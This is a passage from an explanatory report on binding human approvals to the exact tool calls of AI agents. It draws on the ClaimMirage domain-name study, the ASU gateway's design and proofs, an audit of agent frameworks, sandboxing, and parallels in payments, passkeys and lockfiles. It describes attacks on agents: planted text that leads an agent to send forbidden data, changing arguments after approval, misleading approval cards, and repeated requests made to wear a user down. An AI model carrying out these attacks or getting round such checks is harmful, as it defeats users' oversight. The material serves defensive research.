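A model given the official domain won't necessarily use it well. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) tested whether words inside a domain name could change a model's judgement of it. They built names for 64 brands, mostly technology companies, from a misspelling of the brand plus the words "developer-test", then added a claim such as "not-phishing" or "official". Five open-weight models had to decide whether each name should raise a security alert.

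Length alone might affect how suspicious a name looks, so Chiba and colleagues paired the claims with control words that had the same number of letters and hyphens. The control for "not-phishing" was "not-archived". They subtracted the alert rate for the claims from the alert rate for the controls, so a positive gap means the claims made the model less suspicious. The models made 622,080 judgements in total.

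The table shows results for one wording of the task, with the added words in the part of the domain that the attacker would register.

| Model | Had the brand's official domain? | Words added | Alerts with control words | Alerts with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Denials of risk | 90.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Endorsements | 32.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Denials of risk | 100% | 100% |
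| Gemma 3 27B | No | Denials of risk | 88.1% | 55.5% |

When given the official domain, Gemma 3 27B flagged every false name, regardless of any claims in the name. Llama 3.3 70B was also given the domain, but denials of risk in the names halved its alerts. The denial "not-impersonating" had the largest effect, lowering Llama's alert rate by 92 percentage points compared with its control. When Llama wasn't given the official domain, endorsements raised its alert rate, perhaps because it had learned to associate words like "official" with scams.

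Without the official domain, "not-phishing" lowered Llama's alerts by 73 points compared with the neutral control "daily-record", but slightly raised them compared with the control "not-archived". In that setting, most of the apparent effect came from starting the phrase with "not" rather than from claiming safety.

Changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When Chiba and colleagues split the name into labelled parts, the gap for denials of risk fell from 45.3 to 19.8 points for Llama but rose from 23.8 to 51.9 for Gemma 3 12B. A prompt that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

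None of the five is a leading current model, and they judged names alone, without a web page or user request, so the experiment doesn't show how often a newer model would approve an agent's visit to such a site. It does identify a weakness that an accurate approval card can't remove, because even a card that omits the agent's explanation has to show the target's name, and the attacker chose the words in it. Chiba and colleagues recommend that applications check independent evidence before they let such a claim suppress an alert. Ordinary code that compares the domain exactly with the official one, as in SA-CUA, would satisfy that recommendation.

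## Designs that bind an approval to the exact action

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which has the user's phone sign a digest of each tool call. ASU also produced the accurate approval cards in the 15-model experiment. An accurate card is little use if the system then runs a different action, so ASU binds the approval to the complete action, including all its arguments. This method is called effect binding.

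Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval that protects the user. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first condition because the agent can write there too. A one-time code from the user's phone fails the second because it works for whatever call the agent attaches it to.

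### One email through the gateway

Suppose the agent has picked the wrong Jan Novak and wants to email the text of the quarterly report to the supplier. The gateway runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for sending mail, while the agent has only a token for its session. The request goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call with a recipient, a subject and a body. It may add an explanation.
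2. The gateway checks that the mail tool accepts these arguments and rewrites them in a standard form. The result, called the effect descriptor, also records the user, the session, all targets and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the descriptor.
4. A policy determines whether to allow the call, deny it or require approval. A first-time recipient is one reason to require approval. The agent receives only an identifier for the pending request.
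5. The user opens a page on their phone, which comes straight from the gateway. Trusted code has built the card on it from the descriptor.
6. If the user approves, the phone's passkey signs a challenge that contains the digest.
7. The gateway verifies the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent retries with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the email it stored in step 2. If the agent submits different arguments this time, the gateway refuses and sends nothing.

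The user can catch the mistake at step 5, because the card's title includes the supplier's address. If they approve anyway, the remaining steps will send the report to the supplier, as approved.

### The digest and the challenge

Let Δ be the effect descriptor. Its digest is

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)).

JCS stands for JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the way of writing numbers.

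The passkey signs data that include a challenge *c*, which the gateway computes as

*c* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, *h*, id, *n*, *g*})).

The tag is a fixed label that marks the signature as an ASU approval, id identifies the pending request, and *n* is a single-use random value. If the user also chooses to allow similar actions later, *g* is the digest of that standing permission. Otherwise *g* is empty.

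Each value has its own named field because joining the values together could be ambiguous. For example, "12" followed by "3" gives the same text as "1" followed by "23", so one signature might fit two different approvals. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, an earlier design with much the same structure, warn that this kind of ambiguity defeats binding however strong the hash function is, because an attacker doesn't have to break SHA-256 if two different actions already produce the same input to it.

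### What the standard form settles

The gateway's rules for rewriting arguments determine which differences between two calls count.

| Argument | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File path | Make the path absolute, starting from the agent's workspace. Resolve symbolic links if the tool runs on the gateway's own machine. | Links on any other machine |
| Web address | Keep the scheme, hostname, port and path. Reject an address that contains a username or password. | Who wrote the page |
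| Email address | Change to lower case and encode international characters in plain letters and digits. | Who reads the mailbox |
| Shell command | Store the program and each of its arguments as separate items. | What the program does when it runs |

The condition on symbolic links matters a great deal for coding agents because a gateway can follow links only in a file system it can read. If the tool opens files on a developer's laptop and the gateway runs elsewhere, the gateway receives only the path's text. The card can then show a harmless filename that leads to a sensitive file, as in the cases Wiz reported. To prevent this, the machine that opens the file would have to resolve the path, send the result to be shown on the card, and open that same file after the approval.

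The rule for web addresses omits the query, the part after a question mark, which some sites use to select a record. A tool that depends on the query would need to pass its value as a separate argument for the digest to cover it. Lower-casing email addresses can make two different mailboxes look the same if the server distinguishes capitals. International characters in a domain become Punycode, which also makes lookalike letters visible.

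None of these rules can show that an address still belongs to the same person. Yu and colleagues require that nothing affecting authority enter between the user's approval and the action. Ordinary email doesn't meet that requirement, because the mail server looks up the mailbox after the approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest a partial remedy in which the program records the resolved recipients with the approval, then resolves them again just before acting. If the result has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request.

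The design in the slides handles files similarly, by recording a hash of the file the reviewer saw. ASU's descriptor contains a call's arguments, so it covers the report's text when that text is in the body of the email. If the argument is a path to an attachment, the digest covers the path but not the file's contents, which someone could still replace.

### Building the card from the request

The card is all the user sees, so Kodathala and colleagues set rules for it that respond to particular ways of misleading a reader:

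- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and path that the action will reach, so a hidden copy of an email can't stay hidden.
- Values appear in quotation marks with their types, so two different actions never produce the same card.
- Invisible characters appear as visible codes, and long runs of blanks shrink to a count. An agent can't push part of a command off the screen.
- Argument names that the agent chose appear in a separate section with a fixed prefix, so they can't pass for the gateway's own labels.
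- The card flags any command that contains program code to run directly.
- The agent's explanation starts out collapsed and carries the label "untrusted".

The last rule, collapsing the agent's explanation, seems a reasonable compromise because an explanation can help a user understand an unfamiliar action. For the simulated approver who believes the explanation, the card alone made no difference, but removing the explanation cut the attack success rate to 5%. The 15 language models decided almost identically with and without the explanation.

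An approval card can also show too little. In one simulation, a card with only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card, because it omitted details such as an extra recipient or a changed message.

The label on a web page's button may have nothing to do with what the button does, so finding the actual request takes some work. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit. The browser shows them in its own frame, which the page can't alter. When the form is submitted, the browser compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancels the submission if either has changed.

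The card also shows a warning when the user never named an outside recipient. If the user wrote only "Jan Novak", the card would probably flag the supplier's address, which would help the user more than showing the address alone.

Irshad and colleagues tested their card in 24 scenarios with several models. Between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, and none succeeded with it. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the user and rejected suspicious cards, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how people would respond. They left a systematic test of pages that change after approval to future work.

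### Earlier designs

Kodathala and colleagues describe ASU as a deliberately conventional design for testing attacks. They name SUDP and a Microsoft design as its closest predecessors, and don't claim to have invented effect binding.

SUDP (Yu et al., April 2026) protects secrets such as passwords and access keys. The agent proposes an operation, the user signs a hash of it with a passkey, and a separate program called the custodian performs it. The agent never holds the secret, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't steal it for later use. The signature covers the operation's type, target, expiry time and permitted number of uses. SUDP also explicitly requires trusted rendering.

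Microsoft accepted the design ADR 0030 in June 2026 as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the toolkit hashes the complete action, accepts each approval once and blocks the action if any check fails. It also does not count a language model's output as human approval. In their tests, it blocked every change made after approval. They found a small fault in how it writes decimal numbers. Three of five samples would produce a different digest in a checker written in another programming language, which could block a valid action but wouldn't let a false one through.

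*Faramesh* (2026), published in January, had already proposed a compulsory checkpoint that converts equivalent actions from different agent frameworks into one representation.

| Design | What the approval covers | Where the user sees it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDP | One operation that uses a stored secret | A trusted program on the user's device | Written proofs and a working implementation |
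| ADR 0030 | A complete action | Whatever the host application provides | Tests by Kodathala and colleagues |
| Verifiable Action Card | A browser action, with its recipient and amount | The browser's own frame | 24 test scenarios |
| ASU | A complete tool call | A page on the user's phone | Computer-checked proofs, simulations and tests |

### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a security protocol for any number of sessions or finds an attack that disproves it. In their model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every call and explanation, and sees everything the gateway returns.

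They used Tamarin to check 53 statements, or lemmas, about ASU and several weaker designs. All 53 gave the expected result, which for some lemmas about the weaker designs was failure. The most important result for ASU is that if an action runs under an approval, the user approved that same action beforehand. This result depends on three hypotheses, and Kodathala and colleagues tested each by removing it and running the analysis again.

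| Hypothesis | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The user decides from the trusted part of the card | The agent describes a small payment to a friend, and the user approves a large payment to an attacker |
| Only the user can register their first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls |
| The page shows the card that matches the challenge | The page shows one action and gets the passkey to sign another |

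Without the first or third hypothesis, the signature still proves which digest the passkey signed, but not that the user agreed to the action. The statement that each approval runs at most once does not depend on any of the three hypotheses.

An organisation can arrange the second hypothesis, for example by giving each new user a one-time registration link, as ASU does by default. The third requires users to trust the gateway that serves the page. The first is the weakest because the proof only assumes that people read carefully, and earlier experiments found that people often approve requests they should refuse even when the prompt is accurate.

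The model also represents a target as a fixed value. It can show that an email goes to the address on the card, but not who owns that address.

### Changing the action after approval

The proofs concern a model of the protocol, so Kodathala and colleagues also attacked the working gateway. They built nine versions of it, each with a different approval method, and ran 27,108 scripted trials. A simulated ledger recorded what each action did, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own report.

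When the approval covered only a session, three attacks succeeded every time: replacing the arguments after the user approved, reusing an old approval, and redirecting a symbolic link. A one-time code did not stop changes to the arguments or the link. Every version that bound the approval to the action stopped all three attacks every time.

Kodathala and colleagues expected this, because an approval that isn't tied to a specific action can authorise any action. The tests are mainly evidence that the code does what the design requires. Each script used a single technique, so an attacker who adapted to the gateway might find a weakness the scripts missed.

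Standing permissions gave more mixed results. ASU lets a user allow similar actions for a limited time, but such a permission never covers a new recipient, account, path or web address. With a moderately careful simulated approver, this cut the success rate of attempts to reach a new recipient from 20% to zero, because the gateway refused them without requesting approval. With a careless approver, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval could also authorise later actions.

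Binding causes little delay or lost work. The gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval. All 97 harmless benchmark tasks finished under the simulated approvers, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

### An audit of agent frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework that can pause for approval and resume later. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such frameworks and could measure binding in eight. They replaced the language model with a stand-in so that the model's choices wouldn't affect the results.

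The test for each framework was an attempt to change the action after approval. A framework failed if someone could make the change through its ordinary functions, such as the one that resumes a paused run. It received a partial mark if the change required write access to its stored data.

| Framework | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
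| AutoGen | Pass | It ran exactly the code the user had approved |
| Model Context Protocol SDK | Pass | The server kept the arguments |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejected mismatched confirmations, but someone who could write to the session store could change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Agno | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
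| Pydantic AI | Fail | It ran arguments from a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI | Fail | A later piece of code could change arguments that an earlier one had approved |

The audit shows that a developer can't assume a framework's approval pause binds the approval to the exact action. But four failures out of eight don't mean that half of all agents are open to this attack. An attacker would first need access to the resume function, the message history or code inside the application, and a careful developer can restrict that access. Kodathala and colleagues rate the CrewAI gap as low in severity, and they didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

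A published list of affected versions isn't enough to rule out the flaw either. An earlier report described it in Agno up to version 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the newest release they tested.

A design can pass the binding test without showing the user what they are approving. The Model Context Protocol SDK passed, but it sends the server's message to the user unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The protocol's specification calls for a different mode for sensitive requests.

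Five of the frameworks could run an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. Kodathala and colleagues also concluded from the frameworks' interfaces that none produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. The IETF individual draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), which is not an adopted standard, proposes a signed record that could be verified outside the system that created it.

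### When the approved action is the wrong one

A digest matches the stored call even if the agent chose the wrong target. In the case of the two Jans, the mistake is caught only if the user notices that the address on the card is wrong.

In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about proposed actions. Those who saw a conventional short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%. The rate was 32.5% for those who also saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 24.2% for those who used the review screen described earlier. Each group had only 20 people, so these rates are rough.

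The paper's main example shows why binding an approval to a call's exact arguments can be insufficient. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by planted text, the agent copies the detailed invoices into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is correct, the tool is permitted and the filename looks ordinary. An approval bound to this exact call would still authorise something the user had forbidden, because the problem is how the agent made the file.

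The proposed remedy is a monitor that records which sources went into each file and checks the result against the user's instructions. When used as an automatic gate, it reduced unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records, but only 64% when some were missing. It could help with a report that contains the wrong data, but it needs a clear instruction to check against, and "Send the report to Jan Novak" doesn't specify which of the two Jans the user means.

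### Repeated requests and a second device

An agent under an attacker's control can also keep asking until the user gives in. ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical requests, and blocks a session after three refusals. Without these limits, a simulated approver eventually approved a harmful request in every trial, and the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with them. These figures depend on assumed error rates for the approver, but each new request is another chance for a mistake whatever the exact rate. Binding ensures only that a mistaken approval can't authorise a different action.

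The usual answer is to ask for approval less often. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that people start approving automatically when every action is sent to them, and recommends asking only about high-risk actions. In another simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under the second policy used actions that no longer needed approval. Such a policy has to cover the right actions, and an email to an existing contact can look low-risk even when the agent has confused two people named Jan.

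Moving the card to a phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only ASU offered standing permissions. No experiment included an attacker who controlled the computer's display, so the main benefit of a separate device was not tested. A phone is worthwhile if malware might control the computer, or if the user may later need to prove what they signed. Otherwise, a developer would do better to improve the card first.

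### Effects below the tool call

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, points out that a token over the recorded fields of a tool call can't detect effects that arise below that call. For example, an approved command may start other programs while its own text and digest stay unchanged.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers a partial solution, a gate that checks the call's standard form and also requires authorisation for the effects the receiving system will derive from the call's content. This should work best when a program can determine those effects in advance, as with a structured database request. They are much harder to determine for a command that runs a large, unfamiliar project.

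A sandbox limits what a program can reach, regardless of which call was approved. Claude Code has one for shell commands, which Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents as a way to reduce permission prompts by setting boundaries in advance. The operating system enforces these boundaries, so they can also constrain programs that a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access, because a compromised agent could otherwise send out private files over an open network, or use an open file system to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

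A sandbox can protect against some failures that binding misses. If a harmless-looking link leads to a private key outside the project, a sandbox that blocks the rest of the disk stops the agent from opening the key, even if the approval card showed only the link. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can also make file changes reversible. A user could then judge the changes a command had made instead of predicting them from its text.

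But a sandbox, like a test for paths outside the project folder, doesn't show which of two permitted targets the user meant. Both Jans' mailboxes are accessible through the same mail server. A permitted route can also carry data to the wrong place. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), failures along permitted network paths led Anthropic to revise some of its designs.

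*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. For example, an agent confined to one folder may still have a mail tool that runs outside it.

Many users have no such protection. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents don't run a sandbox. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors' developer platforms and found that only OpenAI offered a sandbox as a standalone product, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google mostly left customers to build their own.

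A developer who can't add every protection at once should choose which to add first based on the kind of action. Nearly everything that matters about an email or a payment is in its arguments, so binding the approval to those arguments and showing them clearly on the approval card provide most of the protection. A shell command's text may show very little about its effects, so approving the exact text is much less useful unless a sandbox also limits what the command can reach.

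## Evidence from payments, sign-in and software distribution

Banks, websites and package managers bound approvals to identities before AI agents needed it. The best evidence on the results comes from UK payments, because UK banks report both mistakes and fraud.

### A code for one amount and one payee

In the EU, a customer who makes an online payment often has to confirm it with an authentication code. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires dynamic linking, which ties the code to one amount and one payee. The bank must show the payer both, and changing either invalidates the code. Each code works only once. The bank must also protect the information shown to the payer from tampering until the code has been used, which is close to a legal requirement for trusted rendering. Kodathala and colleagues modelled their method of binding an agent's approval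 to an exact action on this rule.

The rule covers less than the ASU gateway does. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, but the regulation doesn't mention each payee's share. If an agent preparing a payroll swapped two people's salaries, the total and the payees would stay the same, so a code that met only the minimum requirement would still be valid.

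The regulation also leaves open how to identify the payee. Some banks issue code-generating devices that have only number keys, so customers can't enter the letters in an international account number. Asked whether the digits alone would do, the European Banking Authority answered in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* that the code may incorporate a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, provided that the system still meets Article 5's requirements. For example, a bank could store the payment on its own server and tie a random code to that record. The authority has also confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

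Many payments need no code. Banks may skip it for a remote payment of up to €30, within limits on the number of consecutive payments of this kind or their combined value. They may also skip it for payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, though the customer needs strong authentication to create or change that list. The list is a standing approval, like an agent's allow rule, so a mistake made when adding a payee will affect every later payment to that payee.

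Dynamic linking prevents someone from changing the payee after the customer approves, but it doesn't help if the payee was wrong from the start. If a customer copies an account number from a forged invoice, the authentication code will be correctly tied to the forger's account.

Criminals with stolen card details can also persuade the cardholder to reveal a one-time code, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. They then use the code for a single purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet. Adding the card to a wallet is especially valuable because it allows later payments.

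The number of remote card frauds rose 13% in 2025 to almost 3.2 million, but the average loss per case has fallen from £300 to £132 in about a decade. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to the codes and related checks.

### Checking the name on an account

A payee-name check addresses the forged invoice. In the UK's version, Confirmation of Payee, the customer enters a name, an account number and a sort code, which identifies the bank or branch. The customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account, and the customer sees the result before paying. *Confirmation of Payee: The journey so far* (2025), from Pay.UK, which runs the country's main retail payment systems, explains that there is no central database of names. Banks ask each other directly, using a shared directory to find the right bank.

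The check works because the payee's bank holds a name that whoever wrote the invoice can't change. SA-CUA also relies on trusted records, but it needs the user to have the contact already, whereas a bank can check a payee the customer has never paid before.

Building this network took regulation and several years. The six largest banking groups adopted the check in 2020, and the regulator then set deadlines for the rest. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025), 21 of the 29 firms in the next group met their deadline of October 2023, and about 180 of the remaining 250 or so met theirs a year later. By October 2025, only four firms that the regulator believed the rules covered had no system. More than 99% of firms sending payments over the UK's Faster Payments network now offer the check, and customers use it over two million times a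 day.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) cites Pay.UK's estimates that, since Confirmation of Payee launched, claims for payments sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% and losses from some types of fraud by 20% to 40%. A year earlier, Pay.UK put the fall in claims at 53%. The claims figure is particularly relevant to agents because it includes honest mistakes, which fraud statistics leave out.

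These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and the regulator doesn't list the types of fraud that the second estimate covers. The regulator also cites a figure from Form3, a payments software vendor, that a payment is 25 times more likely to be fraudulent if the name doesn't match. If this is right, a mismatch is a good warning sign, but the figure doesn't show how many people heed the warning.

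A name check wouldn't reliably help with the two Jan Novaks. If an agent paid the supplier instead of the colleague, the name would still match because both accounts belong to a Jan Novak. The check could also fail if the agent took both the name and the account number from a fraudulent email. The fraudster could give a real account and its holder's real name, perhaps presenting the holder as the supplier's new accounts manager. The check can catch this only if the name comes from the user or from a record the fraudster couldn't write to.

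### What else changed in the UK

UK Finance divides scams in which customers send the money themselves into two groups. In malicious redirection, the customer means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but the money goes to a criminal. In malicious payee fraud, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is dishonest, such as a seller who never delivers the goods. A name check can help with redirection, but not with a dishonest payee who uses their own name.

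| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from both groups | £420.7m | £576.4m |
| Redirection's share of losses | Over half | Just under a quarter |
| Cases in both groups | 154,614 | 248,070 |
| Redirection's share of cases | 30% | 11% |

Judging by these figures, redirection losses fell by at least a third, from more than £210 million to about £139 million, and cases fell from roughly 46,000 to 27,000. Malicious payee losses rose 35% from 2024 to a record £437 million. Some of that increase comes from older crimes, because UK Finance counts a loss when someone confirms the fraud, and people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam.

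Effective name checks would produce this pattern, but banks also improved their monitoring and warnings and ran awareness campaigns over the same period, so the pattern doesn't prove that the checks worked. Criminals may also have moved to scams that name checks can't detect. If so, the checks protected the payments they were designed for, but prevented less fraud overall than the fall in redirection suggests.

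The other major change was that, since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, which gave them a stronger financial reason to stop the payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that comparable losses then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand improved the most, which Frontier Economics takes as evidence that the reimbursement rule was a key cause.

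The final deadline for name checks was in the same month, so the checks, which Frontier Economics did not evaluate, may account for some of the improvement. The reimbursement rule doesn't easily explain why redirection fell while malicious payee fraud rose, because it applies to both.

Frontier Economics found a fall in losses while UK Finance reported a 19% rise in 2025 because they counted different things. Frontier Economics compared the period after the rule with 2023 and covered only one payment network. It dated each scam by when the payment happened and included only those that victims reported within six months. Its figures therefore leave out many of the slow investment and romance scams that raised UK Finance's total.

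The EU has required a similar service, called verification of payee, since October 2025. It is too early to judge its effect from annual statistics. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports a large rise, but the requirement was in force for less than three months of that year.

### Merchant identifiers in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) brings payment approvals to agents that shop for a user. Google introduced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The Alliance is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications, so the details below may change.

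AP2 calls a signed approval a mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

1. The merchant signs a record of the checkout, including what the user is buying.
2. The agent prepares a payment mandate that contains the payee, the amount and a hash of the merchant's record.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the mandate to the user and obtains a signature. This component must not use a language model.
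4. The company that holds the user's payment details verifies the mandate before it releases a credential for the payment.
5. The merchant verifies a second mandate, which covers the checkout, and completes the sale.

If the agent or the merchant changes the order after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches. The signed data also includes the payee. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a merchant's entry to contain a unique identifier and a human-readable name, and the entry may also contain a website.

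Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0 of the reference code, and it rejected all their attempts to break this binding. The code compares merchants by identifier, so an impostor who copies a shop's name can't collect a payment meant for the shop. The weakness is in the sample approval screen, which shows only the name. The merchant chooses that name, and the sample doesn't limit its length or handle invisible characters. Two merchants can therefore look identical to the user even though the signatures distinguish them correctly. Kodathala and colleagues consider this a problem with the sample, not the signed mandate, because the specification already calls for a trusted surface.

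The current documentation has a related inconsistency. A user can give the agent a list of allowed payees. Each payee must have an identifier, but the specification's short example contains a name and a website but no identifier. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also omits the identifier from its example of allowed merchants. The rule for checking a payment requires the payee to be in the list but does not state which fields must match, so a developer who copied the example might compare names. A longer example elsewhere in the specification includes the identifier.

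The identifier's definition also doesn't specify who issues it. If several companies assign merchant identifiers, two could give "merchant_1" to different merchants, so AP2 would benefit from OpenID Connect's practice of pairing each identifier with its issuer.

AP2 also lets an agent buy something while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. If the limits don't include a list of payees, the agent may choose a merchant the user has never heard of. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs may ask for the user to come back and confirm, but a dishonest merchant has no reason to ask.

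### Why a passkey doesn't work on a lookalike site

People and agents can type a password into a false site, as agents often did in CredLeakBench. A passkey avoids this problem because the user has no secret to type and the browser checks that the site is the one the passkey was created for.

When a user creates a passkey for a website, their device generates a public and a private key for the site's domain and gives the site the public key. To sign the user in later, the site sends a random challenge. The browser adds the address of the requesting page, and the device signs the result with the private key for that domain. The site then verifies the signature and the address.

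On a lookalike domain, the browser finds no matching passkey, so the device signs nothing, even if the page convinces the user. Forwarding a challenge from the genuine site doesn't help the false one, because the browser uses the address of the page the user is visiting. Kodathala and colleagues note that someone who has seen earlier signatures can't use them to produce a new one.

A victim can read a one-time code, like those in UK Finance's report, to someone over the phone, but a passkey has no comparable code to read out. This is a strong argument for passkeys, though the fraud figures come from card payments and don't measure how much passkeys reduce account theft.

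Browsers also restrict passkeys to secure connections, apart from exceptions for software testing. Therefore, an agent that relied on a passkey could not have signed in on the unencrypted pages that misled most models in CredLeakBench.

Passkeys don't protect account recovery. People lose phones, so most services offer another way in, such as an emailed link, a text message or a conversation with support staff. An attacker who can use that route doesn't need the passkey, and may be able to register a new one.

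A passkey also doesn't help a new user identify the right site. If someone opens an account on a lookalike site and creates a passkey there, the passkey will work on that site. Passkeys also don't control what an agent does after a genuine sign-in. An agent signed in to the right mail service can still write to the wrong Jan. The FIDO Alliance has set up a working group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, on how users can delegate actions to agents and how services can distinguish those actions from the user's own.

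### Lockfiles and the cost of fixed versions

Software developers face a similar choice between a name and an exact identity. A project can request a package by a label, such as "latest" or the name of a release, which the publisher can later attach to different code. It can also request any version within a range. In both cases, installing the same project twice may produce different software.

A lockfile records the exact version of each package the developer installed, including dependencies. Many lockfiles also contain a digest of each package's files. At the next installation, the package manager recomputes the digests and stops if any differ. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and replaces the files under an existing version, this check rejects the new files.

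Pinning software to a digest blocks fixes as well as malicious changes, because both alter the files. Someone therefore has to review new versions and update the pin. For example, a user who pinned Claude Code at version 2.1.7 for its symbolic-link fix would have kept the Hugging Face flaw until they moved to version 2.1.163.

That can be a lot of work. Many of the agent tool servers described earlier had published new versions within their first year, and strict pinning would require a new approval for each. An ordinary project may depend on hundreds of packages. Software can propose the updates automatically, but a person who sees only that one digest has replaced another learns nothing about the new code. If developers accept such updates without checking the code, the digest still guarantees that everyone installs the same files, but the approval no longer shows that the developers reviewed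 them.

A lockfile also preserves whatever the developer chose first. If that was a stranger's package, published under a name an AI model invented, the lockfile contains the digest of the stranger's code, and every later installation passes the check.

### First contact

Each of these systems hands the comparison to a machine, but they differ in what they compare against.

| System | What the machine compares | Where the trusted value comes from | What can still go wrong |
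|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking | The payment's amount and payee | The payment the customer approved | The customer approved the wrong payee |
| Confirmation of Payee | The payee's name | The payee's bank | The payee is dishonest or shares a name with someone else |
| AP2 | The merchant's identifier | The signed mandate | The name on the screen misleads the user |
| Passkey | The site's domain | The site where the user created the passkey | An attacker uses account recovery |
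| Lockfile with digests | The package's files | An earlier installation | The first package was the wrong one |

Only Confirmation of Payee takes its trusted value from a party that knew the target before the user did. The others compare the target with an earlier decision, so they detect changes very well but can't correct a mistake in that decision. When an agent encounters a new payee or website, neither the agent nor its user has an earlier decision to rely on.

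The banks' solution is hard to extend to other targets because it depends on institutions that know who holds each account and must answer when another bank asks. A company directory can identify who holds each colleague's email address, but nobody keeps such a record for every mailbox or online shop. Ethereum has no institution that records the owner of every account, which is one reason address poisoning works there. A sender can compare a new address with one they already trust, but can't use the network to check whether the new address belongs to the supplier.
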